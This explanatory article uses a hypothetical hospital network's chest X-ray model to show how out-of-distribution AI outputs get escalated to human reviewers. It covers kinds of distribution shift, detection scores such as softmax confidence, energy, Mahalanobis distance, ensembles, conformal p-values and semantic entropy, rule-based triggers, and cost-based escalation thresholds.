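# Escalating Unfamiliar AI Outputs to Human Reviewers: Triggers, Logs and Evidence

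## What is an out-of-distribution output, and what does escalating it mean?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) output is one that an AI system produces for a case that differs from its training data in a way that may make the output unreliable. Escalating it means passing the case to a human reviewer before the output takes effect. This is a common division of labour, in which software handles routine cases by itself and people handle unfamiliar ones. It works only if the software can identify the unfamiliar cases and the reviewers do better on them than the software did.

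A hypothetical hospital network uses AI to read 10,000 chest X-rays a day and releases some of the reports without a radiologist looking at the images. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested a cautious version of this with a commercial tool on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. The tool sorted each X-ray into "high-confidence normal" or everything else (RSNA, *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*), and a hospital could in principle release reports on the first group without a radiologist's review. It correctly cleared 120 normal X-rays, 7.8% of the total. At that rate, the hypothetical network would release about 780 normal reports a day.

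Warren Gefter, an emeritus radiologist at Penn Medicine, has called AI that reads every chest X-ray on its own "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future", in a debate that Klenske covered for the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). According to AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, he grants that AI does well at narrow jobs such as picking out normal films.

### One film, from arrival to log

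At two in the morning, one of the network's emergency departments X-rays a three-year-old girl with a cough. Her film is the input to a model that the developer trained on adults. The model outputs a draft report, "no acute findings", with a stated confidence of 96%.

Next, an automated check (any software test of an input or an output) compares the film with the training images and scores how unusual it is. The trigger is the rule that any score above the network's limit holds back the draft and sends the film to a radiologist's queue. This film's score is above the limit. The radiologist sees pneumonia in the left lung, rejects the draft and writes her own report, which is the final decision and the only version the ward receives. The log keeps the draft, the score, the trigger, and what the radiologist changed and when.

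A trigger need not involve a score at all. "Patient under 18: escalate" would have stopped the same draft.

The girl's draft report is ordinary text, but it came from an unfamiliar film. People usually use "out-of-distribution output" to mean an output that comes from an unfamiliar input like hers. An output can also be odd in itself. The model might return a heart wider than the chest that contains it, or a paragraph of prose where the hospital's software expects a code. Both can happen on an ordinary adult film, and a simple validation rule catches either one without any knowledge of the training data.

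### Three ways for the data to change

Statisticians treat training data as a sample from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. For the chest model, let X be a film and Y its correct reading. The distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each kind of film occurs with each correct reading. The developer can't observe this distribution directly and has only a large, finite sample from it. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, strictly defines new data as in-distribution when P(X, Y) is the same in use as in training, and as OOD when it differs at all. Taken literally, this definition would put almost every hospital out of distribution in flu season, so the practical definition keeps the clause about reliability.

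If X is a film and Y is its correct reading, then P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X), so either the mix of films or the relation between a film and its correct reading can change. The list of possible readings can also grow.

The three-year-old is a case of unfamiliar inputs, or covariate shift. P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. Pneumonia in a child is still pneumonia, but the film looks different. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group among the things that can shift this way. In *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied adult-trained tools to children without adapting them. Eighteen reported worse performance, with the largest deficits at age two and under. For lung nodules, sensitivity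 (the share of real nodules that a tool finds) fell from 68–100% in adults to 26–68% in children, though those figures come from CT scans, not X-rays.

A new category is a different problem because the model has no label for it. If a film shows pneumomediastinum, air trapped in the middle of the chest, a model without that label cannot give the right answer, however confident it is. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that the model should make no prediction in such cases. A chest model may instead clear the patient. Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXseen*, trained models on three chest diseases, withheld six others, and found that the models tended to classify the withheld diseases as "no disease".

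The effect in *CheXseen* was small. On films that showed only withheld diseases, a model that had never seen those diseases scored 0.028 lower in AUC than one trained on such films without labels for those diseases. AUC measures how well a model ranks diseased films above healthy ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shi and colleagues tested on films from the same source as the training set, and six diseases is a small sample, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

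In the third kind of change, the films stay the same but the correct reading changes. Suppose the network adopts a new guideline that raises the size at which a lung nodule calls for a follow-up scan. The correct reading of a film with a small nodule then changes from "recommend follow-up" to "no follow-up needed". The model has trained on thousands of similar films and will keep giving the old answer. Comparing the film with the training images can't flag the case, because nothing about the image is unusual.

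Papers use the term "semantic shift" in two different ways. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use it for new categories, as most of the field does. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses it for a changed relation between input and answer. The terms "new category" and "changed relation" avoid the ambiguity.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

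An OOD trigger flags unfamiliar cases, but the network's goal is to stop wrong reports. An example with invented numbers shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that 200 of the day's 10,000 films are unfamiliar, and that the model gets 20% of those and 2% of the rest wrong. Suppose also that the OOD trigger is the only one in use, and that it flags all 200 unfamiliar films and no others.

| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
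|---|---|---|
| **Familiar film** | 9,604 films. A routine adult X-ray, correctly read as normal. The report goes out. | 196 films. An adult X-ray with a faint tumour behind the heart, read as normal. The report goes out. |
| **Unfamiliar film** | 160 films. An X-ray from a new make of scanner, correctly read. A radiologist spends time on it for nothing. | 40 films. A toddler's pneumonia, read as normal. A radiologist gets the chance to correct it. |

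The perfect trigger stops 40 of 236 errors, about 17%. The other 196 are in the top right corner, and a better OOD detector would not catch any of them. Many will also have high confidence, so a confidence limit may miss them. The same corner includes films that became errors because the guideline changed.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, ran this thought experiment on real image classifiers. They mixed each of 27 collections of unfamiliar images with familiar test images, used the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would have stopped. Even for new categories, where a classifier is wrong on every unfamiliar image by definition, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most of the experiments. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened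 or pixelated versions of familiar ones. These were small benchmark pictures, and each test added an entire set of unfamiliar images. A hospital presumably sees unfamiliar films more rarely, in which case a larger share of its errors would fall on familiar films, as in the table.

The tool made some confident errors on the Danish films. It flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal films, a sensitivity of 99.1%, but put the other ten in the "high-confidence normal" group with 120 normal films. One in thirteen of the films that a hospital would have released unread was therefore abnormal. The radiologists' reports at those hospitals were less sensitive, at 72.3%.

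*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the bottom left corner. The researchers altered the internal representations of two chest X-ray models in six ways that left every output unchanged to many decimal places. A monitor on those representations raised an alarm all six times, while a monitor on the models' output scores never did. Neither model met the quality standard the researchers had set in advance, so the result provides little evidence about clinical performance. It does show that a statistically sound alarm can concern a change that has no effect on patients.

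Confidence is separate from both of these properties. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. It may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the picture happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs, but it can be uncertain about an ordinary, ambiguous photograph of a dog. Still, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs as related problems, and showed that both kinds of input tend to get lower top probabilities than correctly classified ones. Many detection scores build on that tendency.

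### Where the boundary lies

Sorting films into the rows of the table requires a line between familiar and unfamiliar, and nobody has a clean one. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs step by step and watched a classifier's accuracy fall from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Which step took the photographs out of distribution (OOD) is a matter of choice. They argue that, strictly, only the training images are unambiguously in the distribution. They also mention a tidier definition, on which a set of images is OOD once accuracy on it drops below a floor that the user picks. But that definition applies to sets, and an escalation trigger has to work on one film at a time.

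Knowing what is in the training data also does not settle whether an input is in distribution. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* reports that children make up less than 1% of the roughly 112,000 films in NIH Chest X-ray14, a major public dataset. A model trained on all of it may still have processed several hundred children's films, so there is no useful answer to whether a child's film is "in distribution" for that model.

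Large language models make it much harder to tell what is out of distribution. Their developers mostly don't disclose the training text, so a hospital that uses one to draft reports can't check whether that text included a given kind of case. The text is also so broad that very little is plainly outside it, while almost any long prompt is new in its exact wording. And a model that writes free text has no fixed list of answers that could be missing a category.

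Practitioners therefore often use the intended domain instead, which is the documented range of inputs and conditions for which the developer designed and tested the system. For the chest model, it might read "adults, frontal view, these scanner types". PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft text on AI in medicines manufacturing, asks for such a document under the name "input sample space". The document must cover "all common and rare variations" of the input, and a process expert must approve it before acceptance testing starts. The draft excluded language models from critical uses, though GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency is reassessing this after its 2025 consultation.

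A domain check can work better than a statistical one even when it is much simpler. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) built a detector that compares image features. It flagged 85.4% of children's chest X-rays as foreign to an adult system, missing about one in seven. A rule based on date of birth would miss only the children whose records are wrong. But a domain check covers only what somebody thought to write down, so an adult with a disease that no label describes would pass. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft standard for AI logs, sensibly treats "outlier input" and "out-of-domain inputs" as separate events to record.

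### Three forms of human review

People can check an AI system's work at three different points, and only one of them is escalation.

When a radiologist reviews every output, they read all 10,000 films and treat the AI's report as a suggestion. PIC/S anticipates this for some systems in which a person makes the final decision and the manufacturer has tested the model less thoroughly. This is the only form of review in which a person checks the 196 confident errors before they do harm. However, it saves little labour, and automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it) can make it less effective.

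With review on escalation, a person sees only the cases that a trigger selects, and the other outputs take effect without review. In a simple version from the PIC/S draft, a model may flag a case as "undecided" instead of classifying it when its confidence is very low. Catching errors then depends on the trigger, since a radiologist can't correct the model's reading of a film that never reaches her queue.

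In after-the-fact monitoring, staff or software watch the system's inputs and outputs over time for problems, possibly spotting them within seconds, but don't hold any outputs back. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study, the results reached a dashboard about 20 seconds after each film came in. The input check flagged 78 of 898 films at one site, mostly for real quality problems such as poor positioning. The same score can be used for both escalation and monitoring. Zamzmi and colleagues applied theirs to single films and also averaged it by day. In a simulation, the daily average took no more than a day to reveal a drift from adult to child patients. Gefter, in AuntMinnie's report, doubts that real-time drift detection is reliable enough yet for autonomous reading.

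Monitoring comes too late for the patient whose report has already gone out, but it can use information that isn't available to any trigger at the time, such as a later CT scan or the diagnosis at discharge. Comparing released reports with this later information would let the network find the tumour behind the heart, or notice that the model is still following last year's nodule guideline.

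## Which signals show that a case is unfamiliar to the model?

When the three-year-old's film arrives, nobody knows its correct reading yet, so a trigger can use only the film, the patient's record, the model's output and the numbers the model computes to produce that output. Researchers have turned these into many scores. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists about 20, but most of them use the same few inputs in different ways.

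### Highest class probability

A classifier gives each possible answer a raw number, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = e^z(k) / Σ e^z(j)

Here z(k) is the logit for answer k, and the sum runs over all the answers. The simplest signal is the largest of these probabilities, and the trigger fires when it is too low. The 96% on the girl's draft report is one such probability.

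This signal became the field's baseline in 2016 with *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. One of its tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The highest probability separated the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.93, and familiar photographs from unfamiliar pictures of scenes with an AUC of 0.95. (Here AUC measures how well confidence ranks the first group in each pair above the second.)

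The ranking was useful even though the probabilities were misleading. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The ranking also got worse as the unfamiliar inputs became more similar to the familiar ones. A program trained on newspaper text to label parts of speech had an AUC of 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on weblogs, which are closer to newspaper style. Its average confidence on the weblogs was 93%.

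This signal fails when a model gives a confident answer to an unfamiliar input, like the airplane in the earlier example, or an unsure answer to a familiar one, like the ambiguous dog. Li and colleagues measured the effect of ambiguity on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many of these show objects from several classes, so models are reasonably unsure which label to give them. When the researchers compared these ambiguous pictures with unfamiliar ones, the confidence-type scores separated the two groups with an AUC of only about 0.6.

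Li and colleagues conclude that such scores measure the wrong thing, because they reflect doubt about the label and not whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. This is a strong objection if the goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it matters less to a hospital that wants to stop wrong reports, since an ambiguous adult film is often worth a radiologist's time. The confident errors are a problem for both goals.

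### Energy

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. If every logit rises or falls by the same amount, the probabilities don't change. Suppose the chest model has only three possible readings, and it gives an ordinary adult film logits of 5, 1 and 1 and the girl's film logits of 2, −2 and −2. Both films come out as "no acute findings" with 96% confidence, although every logit is 3 lower for the girl's film.

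The energy score keeps this difference:

E(x) = −ln Σ e^z(j)

The adult's film has an energy of −5.04, and the girl's film has −2.04. Higher energy suggests a less familiar input, so a limit anywhere between the two would escalate the girl's film and release the adult's. Both values come from the general formula, −T ln Σ e^(z(j)/T), with the adjustable temperature T set to 1.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* and showed how it relates to the older score. The logarithm of the highest probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit, so these differences partly cancel in the sum. They cancel completely in the example, where −5.04 + 5 and −2.04 + 2 both equal −0.04. In one of the paper's real examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house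 number had similar confidences of 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

They then tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six sets of unfamiliar images, with the limit set so that 95% of familiar images passed. The highest probability missed 51% of the unfamiliar images on average, and energy missed 33%. AUC improved much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and energy had the lower AUC on two of the six sets.

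Energy fails when an unfamiliar picture contains strong evidence for a known class, because one large logit is enough to make the energy low. Li and colleagues found that every output-based score they tried on models trained on ImageNet was close to chance at distinguishing pictures of striped textures from familiar photographs.

### Distance in feature space

Just before it computes the logits, a neural network has reduced the image to a list of numbers called features. A film can have unusual features even when its logits look normal. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual they are, and Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, made it a standard OOD score. The calculation has three steps:

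1. Run the training images through the network and average the features within each class. This gives a mean, μ(c), for each class c.
2. Compute one covariance matrix, Σ, for all the classes together. It describes how much each feature varies around its class mean, and which features vary together.
3. For a new image with features f, compute d² = (f − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ(c)) for every class, and keep the smallest value.

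Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ scales each difference relative to the usual variation. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a film's difference of 10 units from the mean adds 1 to d² for the first feature and 100 for the second.

Lee and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. A limit that passed 95% of the familiar images caught 32% of the house numbers when applied to the highest probability and 55% when applied to the plain distance. The distance method caught 96% after they altered each image very slightly to reduce its distance, which helps separate the two groups, and combined distances from several layers of the network.

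Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could flag dogs as unfamiliar. It got an AUC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Telling the training classes apart didn't require features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the classifier hadn't learned them and represented dogs much like cats. The same method could miss a rare disease in a model trained on X-rays of adults if the disease resembles a common one in every feature the model uses.

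Irrelevant features also make unfamiliar images harder to detect. Li and colleagues raised the distance's AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average by restricting it to the most useful directions in feature space. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

The distance can also flag every case from a new site. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studied a model that predicts from weather and river-flow data whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. Only 5% of the training days exceeded the Mahalanobis limit, but every day at ten other river stations did. The model was wrong on 34% to 83% of days at those stations, so the alarm was justified overall, but it didn't help identify the worst days. Such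 a limit might likewise send every film from a newly acquired hospital with different scanners to a radiologist.

### Disagreement among several models

Another approach is to train several models and escalate the films on which they disagree. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several networks, five by default, on the same data but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, then averaged their probabilities. The networks should agree where the training data determined the answer and differ elsewhere.

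The average alone can't show whether the networks disagree. The usual measure of disagreement uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when the answers are equally likely:

disagreement = H(average of the predictions) − average of the H(prediction)

Suppose that three of five networks give a film a 95% probability of pneumonia and the other two give it 5%. The average is 59%, which has an entropy of 0.68. Each network's own prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.20, so the disagreement is the difference, 0.48. Now suppose that all five give 59%. The average and its entropy are the same, but the disagreement is zero. The film is probably hard to read, and a sixth network's prediction would be uncertain too.

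This signal fails when all the networks make the same confident mistake, which is quite possible because they learned from the same films. Five networks trained only on adults may all miss pneumonia in a toddler. Li and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds that disagreement reflects uncertainty about which model fits the training data, which shrinks towards zero as the data grow, even though unfamiliar inputs still occur. When they approximated the spread of plausible models for a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as they added training data.

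Disagreement among models can still be a better signal than the amount of past data. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) tested several confidence signals on film ratings that drifted over time. With a good signal, a stricter confidence limit should never lower the accuracy of the predictions that pass it. When the signal was the amount of past data, accuracy fell three times, which was no better than random selection. It fell once or twice when the signal was disagreement among models or how recent the data were. The amount of past data fails here because many old ratings can describe tastes that have since changed.

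### Turning a score into a p-value

An energy of −2.04 or a squared distance of 400 means little without something to compare it with. A conformal p-value makes the comparison with calibration cases, which are familiar cases that the developer has kept out of training:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration cases. Suppose the network has set aside 999 ordinary adult films, and 9 of them have scores at least as extreme as the girl's. Her film's p-value is (1 + 9) / (999 + 1) = 0.01. The lowest possible p-value with 999 films is 0.001.

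The method works with any score and comes with a guarantee, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set out in detail. If a new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance that its p-value is t or lower is at most t. A limit of 0.01 would therefore hold back at most 1% of familiar films on average, or 98 of the 9,800 in the earlier example. (How to choose the limit is the subject of the next section.)

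A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the film has a 1% chance of being familiar. The guarantee also does not cover how many unfamiliar films the trigger will catch, which depends entirely on the score used to compute the p-value. With the distance that failed to separate dogs from cats, most dogs would not get low p-values.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets that the network might have drawn, and the network has only one. With 999 films and a limit of 0.01, the true false-alarm rate would lie between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of possible calibration sets. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, though these can catch fewer outliers. If the 999 films all date from summer, the guarantee may not apply in flu season.

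The p-values from one calibration set also depend on each other, which matters if the network combines them to test whether a whole day's films contain anything unusual. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values, can then produce far too many false alarms. With three new cases for every calibration case and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the real rate approaches 20.5%.

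### Signals from language models

Suppose the network uses a large language model to draft reports or answer doctors' questions about them. Because the hospital can't inspect the training text, most of the available signals measure how uncertain the answer is rather than how much the question differs from the training data.

**Token probability.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

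log P(answer) = Σ log P(token i, given the question and the earlier tokens)

Longer answers get lower scores even when the model is equally confident in each token. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. Developers therefore often divide the sum of the log probabilities by the number of tokens. Wording is harder to correct for, because "no acute findings" and "the lungs are clear" split the probability between them even though a doctor would treat them alike. A fluent but false answer can also have a high probability at every token. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* notes that explanations can be statistically confident and still invalid.

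The simplest method is to use the model's **self-reported confidence**, by asking it whether its answer is true or how sure it is. A more careful version, P(True), has the model produce several answers, shows it the list, and asks whether one particular answer is true or false. The score is the probability that the model replies "true". This method can fail because whatever led the model to a wrong answer may also lead it to endorse that answer.

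**A second model as judge.** Another model can read the question and judge the draft. This helps only if the judge is reliable on the cases where the first model is not, and a larger model isn't necessarily reliable there. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Johann Emmanuel Li (2026) trained a small model to classify the results of clinical trials, then passed the questions it was least confident about to a much larger general-purpose model. Estimated accuracy fell at every handover rate he tried. The larger model was answering the questions itself, not judging answers, but a judge with the same gaps would have approved some of the same mistakes.

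**Semantic entropy.** Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the wording problem by measuring uncertainty over meanings. Their method samples several answers to the same question, ten in the main experiments, and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, and a language model makes that comparison. The method then computes the entropy of the groups:

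SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). If all ten answers have the same meaning, the entropy is zero.

Semantic entropy is also zero if all ten answers are wrong in the same way. If the hospital's model calls the toddler's film normal ten times out of ten, the method will not stop the report. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model may name the right protein variant on one try and a different one on the next. They state that the method does not help when a model has learned something false and repeats it.

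Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, including trivia, biomedical questions and maths problems. P(True) averaged 0.698, entropy based on token probabilities averaged 0.691, and a detector trained on the models' internal states averaged 0.687. The trained detector did worse when the questions differed from those in its training set.

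These models are several generations old. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller today. The grouping step also makes mistakes. In one example, it put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in different groups and so flagged a correct answer.

A language model that only chooses from a fixed list can use ordinary class probabilities instead. The trial-reading model had three possible answers, and after calibration its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 1.7 percentage points. It got 7.3% of all test questions wrong, but only 2.6% of the 80% on which it was most confident. But the test articles came from the same collection as the training articles, so these results are not evidence of how the model would perform on unfamiliar ones.

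### Rules that need no score

For a rule-based trigger, a person writes down a condition, and the software escalates every case that meets it.

| Rule | Example in the hospital network | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Input outside the intended domain | The patient is under 18, or the scanner model is not on the approved list | A child with the wrong date of birth on record |
| Missing data | The record has no date of birth or doesn't state the imaging view | A value that is present but wrong |
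| Output fails a validity test | The report describes the left lung, but the request was for a film of the wrist | A wrong report that is plausible and well-formed |
| High-stakes action | The report would cancel a planned biopsy | An error in a report that the rule treats as routine |

The last rule escalates a case because a mistake would have serious consequences, regardless of how familiar the film is or how confident the model is. It is therefore one of the few triggers that can stop a confident error on an ordinary adult film.

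Rules also give the reviewer a reason for the escalation. A radiologist can tell what to be careful about from "The patient is three years old", but not from "squared distance 400".

Nobody writes a rule for a detector plate that begins to fail, but a feature distance might pick up the change in the images. Scores can miss things that are obvious from the record, such as a child's age. Hospitals therefore have good reason to use both rules and scores, and to escalate a case if any trigger fires. However, false alarms add up. Five triggers that each hold back 1% of familiar films could together hold back up to 5%, which adds to the reviewers' workload.

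Combining scores with each other seems to help less. Yu and colleagues estimated their river model's risk of error from six groups of signals, including the model's confidence, the spread among several models and the Mahalanobis distance. On 1,208 test days, the combination ranked errors with an AUC of 0.889, compared with 0.869 for confidence alone. Removing any one group changed the AUC by at most 0.015.

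Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance to the highest probability, which improved results for some models on pictures of textures but gave no clear advantage on two other sets. This would be expected if the scores share a source. The logits are computed from the features, so both scores will miss an unfamiliar film whose features look ordinary. A date of birth doesn't come from the image, so it can be correct even when everything in the image is misleading.

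### How well the scores detect subtle shifts

Detection results depend heavily on how different the unfamiliar cases are from the training data. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, describes earlier tests in which the easy cases were images of different organs or even cats. The hard cases were diseases that the model had not trained on, which a hospital is far more likely to see.

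The standard scores do poorly on harder tests. Li and colleagues evaluated 14 image models trained on ImageNet, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. The highest probability, the largest logit, energy and entropy each missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average. The uncertainty scores did worse on text. For a language model that classified the relation between two sentences with 96% accuracy, they missed more than 90% of sentence pairs from two other datasets.

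Larger models make unfamiliar cases easier to detect, but the improvement with size is slow. Li and colleagues trained a detector on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector would have. The largest model they tried had trained on internet-scale data. Even with that model's features, the detector's AUC was below 0.95 on unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones, and no score that uses only those features could do better.

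Success on one kind of shift also does not carry over to another. *TASTE* (2026) tested detectors on pictures from different datasets, noisy or degraded versions of familiar pictures, geometric distortions and images altered to fool the classifier. The existing methods' performance varied with the kind of change. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found something similar for a related task, predicting a model's accuracy on a new batch of unlabelled data. It compared ten prediction methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The methods worked on some shifts, such as artificial corruptions, but not across the range of real ones. This is a problem because the easiest test for a developer to run is adding blur or noise to existing films.

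Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, modified chest X-rays and scored how sensitive the model was to the changes. They then sorted the films into four groups by that score. On the most sensitive films, the model's recall (the share of true findings that it detected) was lower by 0.2 to 0.3, although its confidence was high. The researchers designed the score to catch subtle errors on familiar films, which confidence scores and out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors struggle to find. A difference between groups does not yet show that the score would work as a trigger for single films in a hospital.

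A developer can also train the model on examples of unfamiliar inputs. When Liu and colleagues did this with a large collection of extra images, the share of unfamiliar images that the energy score missed fell from 33% to 3%. But the examples have to resemble the unfamiliar inputs that the model receives later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another of their tests, training a model to give low confidence on unfamiliar images cut its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar ones. At the hospital, the model could then read films from a slightly different scanner less accurately than before.

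A detector can be trained on a model's past mistakes, but future mistakes may not resemble them. Doku trained classifiers to recognise "exceptional" cases, which he defined by the size of earlier prediction errors. Their AUC was about 0.71 on the training data and 0.61 to 0.62 on new data from a shifted distribution. Some of that drop may come from overfitting rather than the shift, since the classifiers had already processed the training data. Even so, a network that trains a detector on last year's errors should test it on this year's films before relying on it.

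## How is the threshold for escalation set?

A score can trigger escalation only after someone sets a limit for it. A strict limit sends radiologists many films that the model read correctly, while a loose limit releases more wrong reports. One way to choose is to assign a loss to each outcome and take the action with the lower expected loss.

### The cost rule

C. K. Chow set out this reasoning in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. He assigned a fixed penalty to rejection and left out what happens to the input afterwards. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) restates the rule with an expert who handles the rejected cases and can also be wrong.

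For a single film, let r be the probability that the model's report is wrong, and e the probability that the radiologist's report would be wrong. Let C be the cost of a wrong report and k the cost of a review. The expected costs are:

release: r × C

escalate: k + e × C

The network should escalate when r × C is larger than k + e × C. Dividing both sides by C gives a cut-off for the model's error probability:

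r > k/C + e

Suppose that a wrong report costs 100 and a review costs 5.

| Radiologist's error rate | Expected cost of escalating | Escalate if the model's error probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5% |
| 10% | 15 | 15% |
| 30% | 35 | 35% |

A radiologist who is weak on unfamiliar films should receive fewer of them, unless there is a safer fallback. Suppose a misread costs 100, the model misreads 25% of toddlers' films, and the general radiologist on duty charges 5 per film and misreads 30%. Releasing the model's report has an expected cost of 25, and escalating to the general radiologist costs 35. If a paediatric radiologist charges 15 per film and misreads 5%, escalating to her costs 20, the lowest of the three. The escalation threshold therefore depends on whether radiologists really are weaker on unfamiliar films, which is an empirical question.

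The threshold depends on the harm of a wrong report relative to the burden of a review, not on the absolute size of either. If the network can't agree on how bad a wrong report is, it can work backwards from a proposed limit on the chance of error. With a perfect reviewer, a 1% limit implies that one wrong report is as bad as 100 reviews. Soen and colleagues point out that the penalty for deferral in their objective can act as a limit on how often the system defers, so a fixed review quota also implies a ratio.

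The formula above gives all errors the same weight, but a missed pneumonia is usually worse than a false alarm. In their river study, Yu and colleagues weighted a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. A wrong "safe" prediction is always a miss, so with a perfect reviewer, "safe" predictions are worth reviewing when their chance of being wrong exceeds 1/100, or 1%. For "too warm" predictions, the cut-off is 1/3, or 33%. A hospital would likewise want a much stricter limit for "no acute findings" than for "pneumonia".

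The costs were illustrative, so the researchers varied them. When a miss cost only 5, the total cost was slightly higher with review (0.275 per day) than with the model alone (0.268). When a miss cost 100, review cut the total by 78%.

When errors differ this much in seriousness, the escalated cases are not necessarily the ones the model is most likely to get wrong. The model was 92.7% accurate on all the test days and 93.05% accurate on the days that the researchers' method escalated. It was therefore slightly less accurate on the remaining days, when most of its possible errors were minor.

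Review raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the escalated cases, which by those figures meant better than 93.05% here. In simulations, reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

With 70% accurate reviewers, a version of the rule that accounted for their accuracy escalated 36.8% of days instead of 44.0% and reduced the cost from 1.994 to 1.563 per day. But the cost was only 0.596 per day when the model was made to predict "too warm" more readily and no reviewer was used. A network should therefore adjust the model's decision cut-off for the unequal costs of its errors before paying anyone to correct its output.

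### The rule needs calibrated probabilities

The girl's draft report had a stated confidence of 96%, which implies a 4% probability of error. This is below the 5% cut-off, so the rule would release her report even if the radiologist were perfect.

That would be the right decision if the model's confidence were calibrated for films like hers, so that it was right on 96% of those to which it gave 96% confidence. But a calibration study on adults is no evidence about toddlers. If the model's real error probability on her film is 20%, the rule should escalate it, and a radiologist with a 10% error rate would still be worth consulting.

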